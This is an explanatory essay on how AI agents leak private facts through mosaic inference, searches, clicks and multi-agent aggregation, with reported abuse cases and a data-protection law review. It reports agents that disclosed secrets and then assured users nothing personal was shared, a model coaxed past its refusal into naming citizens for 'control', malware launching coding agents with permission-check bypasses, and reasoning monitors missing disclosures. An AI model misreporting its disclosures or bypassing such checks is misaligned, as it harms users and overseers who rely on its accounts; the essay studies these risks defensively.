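Qiao and colleagues invented this example to illustrate the problem. To measure it, they created TOP-Bench, a set of 1,000 synthetic cases that meet their three conditions for a mosaic. They built each case backwards from a sensitive conclusion, which they chose from a list based on privacy laws and policies. They split the conclusion into two to five fragments and put each one in the output of a different tool, next to information needed for the task. They then wrote a user request that requires all of those outputs but not the conclusion.

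Each case offers the model six tools, some of which return only irrelevant material. The model first sees the request and a description of each tool, and chooses which to use. It then receives the prepared outputs of those tools and writes its answer. Another model judges whether the answer completes the task and, separately, whether it states or clearly implies the sensitive conclusion. The leakage rate is the share of cases in which the answer discloses that conclusion. GPT-5.5 reviewed these verdicts, and a manual check of 30% of the cases matched them about 90% of the time.

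| Model | Tasks completed | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.2% | 86.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 98.8% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.1% | 88.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.2% | 88.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 99.0% | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98.7% | 90.6% |
| Average | 98.0% | 88.6% |

The six models differed little. All of them disclosed the conclusion in 730 of the 1,000 cases, and there were only 20 cases in which none did. The leakage rate was no lower, at 87.9%, in the 59 cases where exposure could do the most serious harm, according to a model-assisted rating.

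Leakage rose with the number of sources an agent had to combine, from 78.7% with two sources to 90.9% with three, 91.4% with four and 93.4% with five. This may be because an agent that draws on five sources tends to explain what each one contributed, which puts the pieces of information side by side in its answer. But the five-source cases concern different conclusions from the two-source cases, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding a source.

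Qiao and colleagues also checked whether the high rates came from details of the test. Leakage stayed above 80% when they removed the irrelevant tools, when they let models open sources one at a time, and when they counted only the third of cases whose wording hinted least at the conclusion.

### Conclusions in the reasoning and in the answer

These results come from models that answered without writing out their reasoning first. Qiao and colleagues ran four of the six models again with reasoning turned on. The average leakage rate in the answers fell from 89.4% to 81.4%, while the reasoning text contained the sensitive conclusion in 82.4% of runs. The 4,000 runs divide as follows.

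| | Answer disclosed the conclusion | Answer did not |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning stated the conclusion | 2,855 | 440 |
| Reasoning did not | 402 | 303 |

The benchmark comes closest to separating inference from disclosure when it compares a model's reasoning with its answer. When a model stated the sensitive conclusion in its reasoning, it left it out of the answer 13% of the time (440 runs). Anyone who can read the reasoning in those runs can still see the conclusion.

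In another 402 runs, the answer disclosed a conclusion that was not in the written reasoning. A monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed about one in eight of all the answers that disclosed one. The model may still have inferred something in the remaining 303 runs, because written reasoning can leave out part of what a model has worked out.

### Privacy instructions and training

The simplest safeguard is to tell the agent to be discreet. Qiao and colleagues tried three instructions: to report only what the task needs, to fit the answer to its recipient and purpose, and to follow privacy law and policy. Without reasoning, these lowered the average leakage rate from 89.4% to between 86.7% and 88.0%. They worked better with reasoning, but the lowest leakage rate was still 69.8%, with the instruction to report only what the task needs. That instruction also reduced task completion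 from 97.9% to 94.2%.

Instructions meant to prevent disclosure can increase it. In *SPILLage*, Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) gave shopping agents background about invented customers, some of it irrelevant to the purchase. When they told one agent not to use irrelevant information, its disclosures rose from 0.59 to 0.86 per action. The researchers suspect that the instruction drew the model's attention to the details it was supposed to ignore. They tested this with only 13 customers, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

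Qiao and colleagues had more success with training, which they tested on Qwen3-32B. They first trained the model on 1,500 answers that complete a task without disclosing the conclusion. They then trained it on 1,800 pairs of answers, one good and one flawed. Some of the flawed answers disclosed the conclusion, some repeated unnecessary private details, and others refused a task that the model could have done safely. Including these refusals matters because a model can avoid all leaks by refusing every task.

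On a separate set of 500 cases, the model's leakage rate fell from 78.4% to 71.2% after the first stage of training and to 64.8% after the second. It still completed 97.4% of tasks, compared with 98.8% before training. Instructions alone reduced leakage only to about 74% or 75% on the same cases.

The trained model still disclosed the conclusion in 64.8% of cases. This figure shouldn't be compared with the untrained model's 88.7% on the main benchmark, because the separate set was easier in this respect. Because the researchers generated both sets by the same process, the result does not show whether the training would carry over to a real person's files. They ran the trained model without reasoning, so the effect of combining training with reasoning is unknown.

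### What the 88.6% figure measures

Qiao and colleagues designed every TOP-Bench case to contain a mosaic, a set of records that together support a sensitive conclusion. The 88.6% figure therefore estimates how often an agent discloses such a conclusion when its task makes it read a mosaic. How often this would happen in everyday use also depends on how common such tasks are, which they warn their benchmark does not estimate. At a rate of 88.6%, an agent would make about four disclosures per 1,000 tasks if one task in 200 were like this, and about 177 if one in five were.

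The prepared outputs also limit the test. Each source the task requires contains a fragment, so an agent can't finish the job without reading every fragment. The benchmark therefore measures what an agent leaves out of its answer, and an agent can't score better by reading less. A real agent preparing an expense report might never open the search history, or it might open far more than six sources.

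The sensitivity of some conclusions is also debatable. Qiao and colleagues publish only one case in full, and its conclusion is that a person "has packet addressing signals in a network communication trace", which few people would recognize as a secret about themselves. Another published case involves a clearly sensitive conclusion, that someone has a criminal-justice marker on their record. Qwen3-32B disclosed it, while GPT-5.4 completed the task from the same records without disclosing it.

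In both cases, one record contains a code and another explains what it means. An agent has to do little more than look the code up, and the result is close to certain. The traces on Dana's laptop, by contrast, left the probability of hospital treatment at about 33% when two of them shared a likely cause. TOP-Bench shows that agents readily join records and report what they find. It provides much less evidence of how often they would report a weak guess, and it doesn't count false conclusions.

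More realistic tests better show how agents behave, though they mostly concern facts that a record already states. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint study by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea. The institutes gave three unnamed models 12 office, customer-service and personal tasks, with working tools and a simulated user. The models met between 80% and 100% of the safety criteria, depending on the model and the setup. But a single lapse makes a run unsafe, and only 15% to 58% of runs were both fully correct and fully safe.

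The agents generally recognized passwords and access keys as sensitive, but they did worse when the context was subtler or the user was insistent. In one task, a customer kept asking for a supplier's name and prices, which the agent was not allowed to share. In Singapore's runs, two of the three models met fewer than half of the safety criteria on this task, and the third met all of them. A conclusion an agent pieces together from several files is more like the subtler cases than like a password, because nothing in the files marks it as secret.

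### Telling people facts about themselves

TOP-Bench gives the model that judges leakage the sensitive conclusion and the agent's answer, but not the identity of the answer's recipient. A private note to the user therefore counts the same as a report to the user's manager. Telling users something about themselves arguably isn't a leak, since the records are theirs and they usually know the fact already.

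Telling users what an agent has inferred about them can protect them. If an agent tells Dana that her files suggest she is having hospital treatment, she can correct it or restrict what it reads. She has no such chance if the agent keeps the conclusion to itself. Training a model to leave such conclusions out of its answers may hide them from the one person who could object, while the model still acts on them.

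An unrequested conclusion can cause harm even when only the user sees it. It may reveal something the user didn't know about another person, such as a partner's affair or a colleague's illness. If it is false, it may alarm the user needlessly. The user may also forward the text without reading it closely, especially in a routine report. And if the agent saves its answer, a later session may repeat the conclusion to someone else.

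Roh and colleagues judge whether a disclosure is appropriate using contextual integrity, a framework from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. They consider who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared. The disclosure is appropriate if it fits what people reasonably expect in that setting.

Suppose an agent writes that Dana has treatment every Tuesday. The sentence is useful in her private weekly plan, and it may be necessary in a medical leave request that she has asked the agent to draft. It exposes her illness if the agent includes it in an update to her whole team. Even the leave request becomes a problem if the agent sends it before Dana has decided to apply.

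In one of Baek and colleagues' tasks, an agent has to arrange a meeting with another company and send everyone a summary of the previous one. The notes include a reminder to decide whether to sue that company. The agent must include the reminder in an e-mail to its user's colleagues and leave it out of anything the other company receives. A filter that checks only the reminder's text can't get this right, because whether to send it depends on the recipient.

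The missing recipient also makes one TOP-Bench result hard to interpret. When Qiao and colleagues told models with reasoning turned on to fit their answers to the recipient, leakage was still 71.4%. Some of those disclosures may have gone to recipients entitled to see them. Scoring answers to the user separately from answers to other people would show how many.

### What an agent's searches reveal

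An agent can also disclose a fact through the steps it takes before writing an answer. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that answer questions by searching both a company's private documents and the web. It assumes an observer, such as a search provider, who sees every web query in order but none of the documents, reasoning or answers.

In one example, an agent searches the web twice for how much online traffic grew in 2020 at a company called Lee's Market. It finds the figure, 15%, in a private document. The next question depends on that figure, so the agent searches for something else that was also 15%. No single query reveals how much the company's traffic grew, but an observer who sees all three can guess.

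The benchmark has 1,001 tasks, each a chain of questions that build on earlier answers. Another language model acts as the observer. A task counts as leaking if the observer recovers at least part of a private fact, whether or not it is given a question about that fact. Most of the training experiments used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and tested it on a company whose documents it had not seen in training.

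| Agent | Whole chain solved | Tasks that leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.7% | 34.0% |
| Trained only to solve tasks | 59.3% | 51.8% |
| Trained to solve tasks and protect privacy | 58.1% | 6.5% |
| The same, with names filtered out of its queries | 52.6% | 1.1% |

Training the agent only for task success increased leakage, partly because the agent learned to send more web queries (7.4 per task instead of 3.8), which gave the observer more to infer from. A privacy instruction lowered the untrained agent's leakage to 25.5%, mostly because the agent searched less. The effect of such instructions varied widely between models.

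The privacy training worked much better. Gurung and colleagues rewarded the agent for finding and choosing the right document, and penalized it for revealing queries. To set the penalty, they trained a second small model to estimate the probability *P* that a set of queries leaks something. Let *w* be the agent's latest batch of queries, *W* its recent queries including that batch, and *W*∖*w* the same queries without it. The penalty is the larger of two costs:

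Direct cost = max(0, *P*(*w*) − 0.5)

Mosaic cost = max(0, *P*(*W*) − max(*P*(*W*∖*w*), 0.5))

The direct cost penalizes a batch of queries that is revealing by itself, while the mosaic cost penalizes one that makes the earlier queries more revealing. Suppose the leak probability is 0.3 for the new batch alone and 0.4 for the earlier queries, but 0.9 for all of them together. The direct cost is zero and the mosaic cost is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so the agent receives a penalty even though the new batch looks harmless by itself. With only the direct cost, 15.1% of tasks leaked, compared with 6.5% with both costs.

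The trained agent sent 5.1 web queries per task, more than before training. Only 16.8% of them named the company, down from 42.9%, and 5.3% contained a percentage, down from 17.3%. The agent could still find the right pages because a search for a public document about an industry trend rarely needs the name of the company interested in that trend.

The leakage rates depend on how capable the observer is. When Gurung and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 as observer and judge on 100 of the tasks, leakage was 52.0% before training and 14.3% after, compared with 38.3% and 7.3% for the original observer on the same tasks. The observer could still work out what the trained agent was researching in about a quarter of tasks, which the headline figure doesn't include.

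Like TOP-Bench, this is a stress test. The researchers discarded web questions if a model's trial searches never included the previous answer, so the remaining tasks encourage an agent to include private details in its searches. The observer sees one complete task at a time, with no other people's searches mixed in. The secrets are business figures rather than personal facts, but an agent faces much the same problem when it looks up the side effects of a drug named in its user's medical letter.

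### Clicks that give a fact away

An agent can reveal information about a user to a website through what it clicks as well as what it types. Browsers normally stop one site from reading another's data, but an agent that visits both carries what it reads on one to the other.

*AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman et al., 2026) measured how often agents' actions reveal private facts about their users. In one of its 100 tasks, an agent checks its user's record in a trade union's list of members, then registers the user for a community event on another site. That site offers registration through various organizations, including the union, or without one. The user has told the agent not to reveal personal details to any website, but agents registered through the union in 90.3% of sessions, which revealed the user's membership to the event site.

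Agents that had learned a secret chose the option that matched it in 61.1% of 7,630 sessions across six models. The researchers varied the secret and shuffled the order of the options to rule out a general preference for certain options. Agents chose a given option only 1.2% of the time when they had learned a different secret. Agents that had learned no secret chose the neutral option in 87.2% of sessions.

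The agents often appeared to understand the instruction. In 1,383 sessions, an agent wrote in its notes that it would not share what it had learned, but in 56.7% of those sessions it revealed the information anyway. In about a third of all sessions where an agent leaked information, it assured the user that it had disclosed nothing personal. Baek and colleagues saw a similar failure. An agent noted that it must not show a customer the company's internal risk flags, included them in its message to the customer, and then reported that it had not. Users therefore can't rely on an agent's account of what it has disclosed.

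Agents often gave away a user's occupation, subscription level or security settings, but rarely revealed the user's bank or health provider. They seem to treat an account with a bank or clinic as private, but not the choice of a page that fits the user's job.

Users may have wanted some of these choices. When a clinician asks for relevant resources, the collection for clinicians is more useful than the general one, and the privacy instruction conflicts with the request. This reasoning doesn't justify the disclosure in the union example. All the sites were simple imitations, so the rates may differ on real ones. The agent usually read the secret in a single record, so most of these cases are direct disclosure through an action rather than mosaic inference.

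The same kind of leak occurs on real websites. On Amazon, Roh and colleagues found that one agent running GPT-4o revealed irrelevant facts about the customer 905 times through clicks and similar actions, and 182 times through typed text. They conclude that actions leak about five times as much as text. But the ratio depends on the site, since the same agent on eBay leaked more through text, 58 times, compared with 28 through actions. Brave, which makes a competing browser, reports in *Privacy risks of agentic oversharing on the Web* that in September 2025 Perplexity's Comet browser copied users' conversation histories into the search boxes of other sites.

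Running a model on one's own computer doesn't hide the sites it visits. In *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025) studied what an observer such as an internet provider could infer from seeing only which sites an agent contacts and when. A research agent visits 70 to 140 sites per question, many more than a person would. From these records, the researchers recovered about 73% of the content of the original questions, by their own measure of similarity. Over several sessions, they also inferred up to 19 of 32 traits of invented users. The attack assumes that the user has no VPN or similar protection to hide the sites.

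### Facts divided among several agents

Companies sometimes split data among agents, so that one handles purchases and another handles insurance. No single agent then has enough data to infer a sensitive fact, but someone who can question all of them may be able to infer it by combining their answers.

*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) uses 119 invented scenarios to test what a questioner can learn by combining several agents' answers. In one scenario, one agent can match customer numbers to names, another can look up which customer bought a blood-pressure monitor and a cholesterol test, and a third has insurance records. From their combined answers, the questioner learns that a customer named John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, is checking himself for one. Other scenarios have the same structure but lead to harmless conclusions. The researchers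 gave the questioner a correct plan in advance, so the results show what a well-prepared questioner could learn.

They compared several defenses. In the simplest, each agent reasons step by step about its own data before it replies. In another, each agent also considers what the questioner may be trying to find out. In a third, the agents share their records of the conversation and vote, and any one of them can block a reply.

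| Agents' model | Defense | Sensitive fact at least partly recovered | Harmless conclusion reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Plain reasoning | 68.9% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | Considering the questioner's aims | 11.2% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | Shared records and a vote | 13.5% | 70.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Plain reasoning | 65.9% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Considering the questioner's aims | 3.4% | 52.9% |
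| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Shared records and a vote | 10.1% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5 | Plain reasoning | 29.5% | 63.6% |
| GPT-5 | Considering the questioner's aims | 5.8% | 61.6% |
| GPT-5 | Shared records and a vote | 12.0% | 66.3% |

With plain reasoning, Qwen and Gemini did not distinguish harmful combinations from harmless ones, and the questioner succeeded equally often with both kinds. An agent that sees only its own table has little information to tell them apart, because a request to match a number to a name looks the same in either case. GPT-5 did much better from the start.

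When the agents considered the questioner's aims, they blocked most of the harmful combinations, but with Qwen and Gemini they also blocked many harmless ones. Voting let through slightly more sensitive facts but kept the agents more useful. To vote, however, the agents have to share the questioner's questions and their own replies, and that shared record contains the same fragments that the company had divided among them.

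## Profiling people with hijacked agents or stolen files

The agents in the tests above disclosed private facts while doing ordinary work. A person can also deliberately use a model to search someone's files for such facts.

How someone can use an agent to profile a victim depends on who holds the files and who directs the agent. A thief can copy files from the victim's computer and have an agent analyse them elsewhere. Malware on the victim's computer can instruct an agent the victim installed. An employer may control both the work computers and the agents on them. Someone who shares a computer with the victim can ask the agent on it about the victim, often from the same user account.

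Permission prompts and folder limits on the victim's computer don't protect files that a thief has already copied. These controls can stop malware that relies on the victim's agent, but only if the malware can't turn them off. An employer or partner who controls the settings can approve any file access the agent requests.

### Profiles from stolen browsing records

The clearest documented case involves an infostealer, malware that copies passwords, browser data and other files and sends them to criminals. Criminals call the data from one infected computer a log. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a member of a Russian-speaking hacking forum who used Claude to analyse such logs. The system sorted the sites each victim had visited into categories, such as gaming, ranked the victim's interests by number of visits, and combined the results into a behavioral profile.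 The member showed this work to others on the forum.

This shows that someone built a profiling system and thought other criminals would be interested in it. Anthropic does not say how many people the system profiled, how accurate the profiles were or whether anyone used them. It says the system allowed more sophisticated targeting in later attacks, but it does not describe any such attack. One sentence about the actor's methods also appears word for word in Anthropic's account of a different malware developer, so that sentence is weak evidence about this case.

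A simple program with a list of websites could do most of this sorting and counting without a language model. Anthropic does not say whether the profiles also contained mosaic inferences.

### Profiling cases from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes several actors who combined personal data other than infostealer logs, but it contains no second case of profiling from those logs. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and all involve its own models, so they don't show how common profiling is.

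A French-speaking activist broke into systems used by European political parties, media and think tanks. The activist used Claude to build a search engine that combined the stolen data with tens of millions of records from other breaches, including national health identifiers. Anyone who found it on the dark web could search by name for people linked to the targeted political movement. The system mostly matched identity and phone numbers across sources. Like the page with Dana's address and gym schedule, it could harm people just by combining recorded facts.

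Other actors asked Claude to draw conclusions about people. One, whose aims matched those of the Chinese government, fed it messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude helped identify people in Syria who might be vulnerable because of money trouble, separation from their families or disillusionment. The actor also looked for people with relatives in Xinjiang, whom the Chinese authorities could pressure. Unlike the infostealer case, this one shows someone acting on the profiles, as the actor then tried to recruit targets as informants, in some cases by offering payment.

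In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account used to build a commercial surveillance platform, which was at the pilot stage when Anthropic found it. The operator gave Claude about 25 social media posts at a time and asked for each writer's location, demographic group and political leanings, with confidence ratings. None of the attribute-inference studies described earlier tested how reliable such ratings are, so a customer would have little basis for trusting them.

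A ban stops such users only if they depend on the company's service. Anthropic also banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform uses models on local hardware to write a dossier on any phone number its users enter, so the ban did not stop it from working. A thief could also analyse stolen files with local models.

### The Nx attack and the search for secrets

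Also in August 2025, attackers used agents that victims had already installed to find valuable files. They stole the token that the makers of Nx, a popular tool for building software, used to publish new versions. On August 26 they released malicious versions, which remained available for four hours, according to Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*.

Installing one of these versions ran a script that copied access tokens from the computer. The script also looked for the command-line agents Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the agent with options meant to bypass its permission checks and told it only to list files likely to be valuable, such as cryptocurrency wallets and configuration files. Kurmi (2025), in *s1ngularity*, calls this the first known case of malware using developers' AI tools in this way. The malware put what it collected on public pages in the victims' own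 accounts on GitHub, a site where programmers store code.

The agents contributed little to the theft. GitGuardian (2025), a company that searches for leaked credentials, examined 366 systems where the malware had targeted an agent. The agent wrote the requested list on only 95 (26%). In *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, the security company Wiz reported finding fewer than 100 working secrets in more than 20,000 files taken with the agents' help. In total, more than 2,000 verified secrets leaked in that phase of the attack.

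Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests it received, and a default restriction to the working folder stopped almost a quarter of the requests to Gemini. In many other cases, the agent searched only Nx's own folder and listed 14 or 15 harmless files. These results describe the agents of August 2025, and Wiz found that the attackers' wording affected how often the agents refused.

A wallet file is worth stealing by itself, so the agents didn't need to combine files or infer anything about the files' owners. This makes the defense simpler. People can keep keys in the operating system's protected storage instead of in ordinary files, and replace any that a thief has copied. Within four days of the attack, GitHub had revoked so many of the stolen tokens that only about 5% still worked. A person can't replace a stolen browsing history. Protecting a single file doesn't prevent mosaic inference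 either, so people have to limit how much an agent or thief can collect.

A later attack also used victims' own agents. Someone put malicious code into version 1.8.12 of an editor extension for Trivy, a program that checks software for security flaws. NVD's *CVE-2026-28353 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes the code as designed to use a local coding agent to collect and send out "sensitive information". The entry does not specify whether the attackers wanted passwords, personal information or both. GCVE (2026), another vulnerability database, dates the disclosure to March 5.

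### Theft of agents' own histories

An infostealer can also take the records that an agent has already gathered in one place. In February 2026 Hudson Rock, a company that tracks infostealers, reported that one had copied files belonging to a victim's OpenClaw assistant. They included the agent's memory files, which Hudson Rock thought "likely" held daily logs, private messages and calendar events. The company inferred this from the agent's instructions, which encouraged it to read and organize material freely.

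SC Media explains that the malware found OpenClaw's files in a broad search for file types that often contain sensitive data, rather than by targeting OpenClaw. Hudson Rock expected criminals to develop modules specifically for agents' files, according to The Hacker News (2026).

Criminals have since begun to target the files that AI tools store. In *Infostealers Have Found a New Target*, Rubín examined the lists of data that infostealers are set to collect and found entries for Claude, Codex, Cursor and several other AI tools. The files can include access tokens, prompt histories and entire conversation databases. One infostealer that collects data from Cursor and Claude appeared in more than 5,000 samples over 30 days. Many infostealers download their lists from the criminals who run them, so the criminals can use a single update to target another agent on computers that are already infected.

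Over three months, Rubín's company, Gen Digital, also detected two infostealers that target agents' data among tens of thousands of its customers. The two counts are of detections, not successful thefts, and may overlap. Like Kramer, Rubín warns that an agent's records could together give a detailed picture of someone, but he does not report that criminals are building such profiles.

### What a profile adds to a theft

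A thief with a stolen password can already break into an account, but a profile can help the thief choose which victims to focus on. In the first half of 2026, Rubín's company detected infostealers of all kinds on the computers of more than 500,000 users a month. No criminal group could read that many logs by hand. In the Reddit experiment, GPT-4 cost about four cents per profile. At that price, analysing 10,000 logs would cost less than $400, although a log may contain much more text than a few comments.

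Profiles can also help criminals decide whom to extort and how much to demand. In another case from August 2025, a criminal used Claude Code in thefts that may have affected at least 17 organizations. Anthropic reports that Claude analysed the stolen financial data to set ransoms and wrote plans for making money from the data, including by extorting individuals. In a simulated example that Anthropic published, the plan is to threaten major donors with disclosure of their donations. The company does not say whether the criminal threatened any individuals.

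Knowing more about a victim also makes it easier to deceive them. An employee may ignore a generic request to reset a password but answer a message that mentions a project they discussed with an agent that morning. Personal details can also help spies decide whom to target further. According to Anthropic, a Russian espionage group did this by combining guest records from hotel systems with data from guests' own devices. It was particularly interested in people connected with Ukraine.

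Exposure can harm people even if no later crime follows. A person may lose a job, a relationship or their safety because others learn about their illness, sexuality or politics. The activist's search engine could expose people's political ties even if nobody demanded money from them.

### Profiling at work and at home

Neither of Anthropic's two reports describes an employer profiling staff from the files on their computers. The closest case is a Russian-speaking user who ran content for a radio station in the Central African Republic. The user had Claude write contracts requiring loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. The operation then scored staff articles and asked Claude whom to keep and whom to dismiss. According to Anthropic, when Claude pointed out that the scoring favoured certain political views, the user gave the criteria neutral names and continued. The operation judged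 work that employees had submitted, but an employer with access to their messages could score those in much the same way.

The reports also contain no case of someone profiling a partner or another member of their household, but this is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen. Anthropic looks for notable misuse, and it would find it hard to tell a person who asks an agent to summarize the past month's activity on a shared laptop from a person asking about their own activity.

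A partner also knows things that a distant thief does not, such as whose appointment a calendar entry describes or which nights someone came home late. This background can make even a weak clue seem convincing, as with the colleague who already suspected that Dana was ill.

### When the profile is wrong

Criminals can make money from profiles that are usually wrong. Suppose a threat to reveal an illness costs 10 cents to send, and one in 200 recipients who have the illness pays $500. If only 15% of recipients have it, as in the earlier example of a rare condition, each threat brings in about 37 cents on average, so the sender has little reason to check the profiles. Some recipients who don't have the illness may also worry that their family or employer will believe the claim.

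A mistake can do more harm when the person using the profile has power over its subject. Anthropic describes a user linked to a Chinese police academy who asked Claude for a report on possible unrest. Claude refused at first, but after more prompting it named ten private citizens as targets for "control", with measures such as coercive questioning and close monitoring. Anthropic does not say whether the assessments were accurate or whether the police acted on them. The ten people would probably have had no chance to correct the assessments.

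Warnings about weak evidence may not reach the people who make decisions. In a case involving Russian state media, Claude marked some claims as unverified, and the user told it to remove the warnings and present everything as confirmed. A user can do the same with a profile. If an agent reports that Dana "may be" having hospital treatment, someone can change "may be" to "is" before sending the report to her employer.

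The operators of an election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia used Claude to work on intelligence dossiers containing allegations they had invented, including against an opposition politician. Claude's research found nothing to support the allegations about named people. A reader who sees only the finished dossier can't tell whether its claims came from real files, mistaken inference or invention.

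## Data minimization applied to agent access

An agent that reads fewer files has less to reveal, whether by accident or through misuse. European law requires organizations to limit the personal data they use, a principle called data minimization, and Maryland has a stricter version. Legislators wrote these rules with companies' customer records in mind, so it is less clear who must obey them when an agent works through files on someone's own computer. The rules also limit how much data an agent uses, but they don't directly limit what it can infer from that data.

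### A rule that depends on a purpose

Article 5 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) requires organizations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes". The data must also be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for those purposes. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, advises organizations to identify the minimum they need and hold no more. Ireland's Data Protection Commission adds in *Principles of Data Protection* that an organization should settle its purposes by the time it collects the data.

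In the earlier example of the full disk, the agent needs to know the size of the folder of ultrasound scans, but it doesn't need to see the scans. The data should also be "adequate", because an agent that sees only sizes might recommend deleting a family's only copy of its medical records.

Article 25 of the GDPR requires organizations to process, by default, only the data that each specific purpose needs. It covers how accessible the data are as well as how much an organization collects. This requirement is hard to reconcile with coding agents that can read almost a whole disk by default. But an agent that can open a file has not necessarily used it, and no court appears to have decided whether Article 25 covers access that an agent never uses.

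Data minimization limits access to what a purpose requires, so a broader purpose permits more access. In *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026) point out that companies tend to define purposes broadly, for example as "improving services", and propose measuring need against the task a user has authorized instead. In October 2026 they also reviewed the documented privacy settings of 30 AI products. Only 7 of the 29 products where the setting could apply let users opt out of analytics or product improvement, and only 6 of 30 let them opt out of human review. The documentation stated the default for only 40% of settings, so users often can't tell whether they need to change anything.

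Maryland's privacy law, which took effect in October 2025, comes closer to this proposal. Under the Maryland General Assembly's *Senate Bill 541*, a business may collect only what is reasonably necessary and proportionate to provide a specific product or service the person requested. Byte Back's *Maryland Legislature Passes Consumer Data Privacy Bill* (2024) contrasts this with Colorado's law, which bases necessity on the purposes a company has stated.

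The codified text published by Counsel Stack is stricter about sensitive data. A business may not collect, process or share such data unless this is "strictly necessary" for the requested product or service, and may not sell it at all. The person's consent makes no difference, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maryland Privacy Crackdown Raises Bar for Disclosure Compliance*. Maryland's list of sensitive data includes health, religion, sexual orientation and immigration status. Neither that list nor the GDPR's list of specially protected data includes debt or job searches, so the agent that told a manager about its user's possible job search would have revealed nothing on either list.

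Maryland's test still depends on how a company describes its product. If someone requests an assistant that "knows everything about your life", the company can argue that the assistant needs to read everything. Whether that argument succeeds depends largely on how courts interpret "specific".

### Who has to obey the rule

When Dana asks an agent to plan her week, the GDPR does not apply to her, because it excludes "a purely personal or household activity". This exemption does not cover the company behind the agent. According to the European Union's *Recital 18* (2016), an explanatory note to the regulation, the GDPR still applies to organizations that provide the means for such activities.

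The company's duties under the GDPR depend on its role. Most fall on the controller, which decides why and how to process personal data, and fewer on a processor, which handles data on a controller's behalf. A provider that stores Dana's files to train its models or check for abuse has chosen those purposes itself, so it is probably a controller for those uses. Its role is less clear when it only carries out her request.

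If the model runs entirely on Dana's computer, no company receives the files, and the GDPR may not apply to anyone. Running the model locally therefore gives her files the most protection from outsiders but the least legal oversight, which matters most when the files concern other people.

The EU Court of Justice has interpreted the household exemption narrowly. It ruled that the exemption did not cover a Swedish woman who described fellow church volunteers on a public web page, or a Czech homeowner whose security camera filmed the street. Dana would probably lose the exemption if her agent published what it had learned about a friend. A partner who has an agent summarize Dana's messages and tells no one may still be exempt, although other laws, such as those on stalking or intercepting messages, may apply.

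The household exemption doesn't cover employers. An employer is normally the controller for an agent it runs on work computers, and it can't easily rely on employees' consent, because regulators doubt that people can freely refuse their employer. Maryland's law protects employees much less, because it exempts data that an employer collects and uses in the context of someone's job. It also covers only businesses that handle the data of at least 35,000 consumers a year, or of 10,000 if they earn more than a fifth of their revenue from selling personal data.

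The friends and colleagues who appear in Dana's files have GDPR rights against a provider or employer that acts as controller. The controller must normally tell people when it obtains their data from someone else, but may be excused if this would take disproportionate effort. Providers are likely to rely on that exception when a mail archive includes thousands of correspondents.

Maryland's wording requires the product or service to be one requested by the person whose data the business handles, and a friend who mentions a diagnosis in an e-mail to Dana has requested nothing. Under a literal reading, a provider that counts as a controller could never process that e-mail, however useful it was to Dana. A court would probably look for a narrower reading, since the literal one would disable most mail assistants.

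In a January 2026 report on agentic AI, the UK's data protection regulator warned that organizations might define their purposes for using data too broadly in order to allow open-ended tasks, and that agents might process more personal information than their instructions require. It also listed the risk that agents might unintentionally infer specially protected data, and stressed that organizations remain responsible for the agents they deploy.

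### Inferences as personal data

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing data that reveal, for example, a person's health, religion or sexual orientation, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. In 2022, the EU Court of Justice ruled in case C-184/20 that this includes data from which a reader can deduce such facts. A Lithuanian law required certain officials to declare their private interests, including a partner's name, for publication online. The court held that publishing the name counts as processing sensitive data because it can indirectly reveal the official's sexual orientation.

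Two later rulings read the prohibition more broadly. In a 2023 case about Meta, the court held that it applies whether or not the information revealed is correct. The court also held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition. In 2024 it held that an order for medicine from an online pharmacy is health data, even though the customer may be buying for someone else.

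Under these rulings, Dana's calendar block, parking map and visit to the leave page could together count as health data, even if she is only taking an evening class. But the court has not said how probable a conclusion must be. If a 33% chance of hospital treatment is enough, a large share of ordinary files would need special protection. American courts faced the same difficulty with mosaic claims, where almost any record might reveal something.

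California's privacy law explicitly counts inferences as personal information when a business draws them to create a profile of a consumer's preferences, characteristics or behaviour. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that consumers may ask to see inferences a business generated itself, even from public records. An agent's memory file about its user would fit the law's definition better than a single remark in an expense report, which may not be part of any profile.

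Under EU law, data without names can be personal for one holder and not for another. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), an EU agency that deals with failing banks had sent the consultancy Deloitte comments from shareholders and creditors, with codes in place of names. The EU Court of Justice held that such data may be personal for the agency, which can match codes to names, but not for a recipient with no reasonable means of doing so.

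An agent can change what counts as a reasonable means of identifying someone. A table of customers without names is clearly personal data if the agent can also open the invoices that identify them. Results from Lermen and colleagues suggest that, even without the invoices, a web search may now be enough to identify them.

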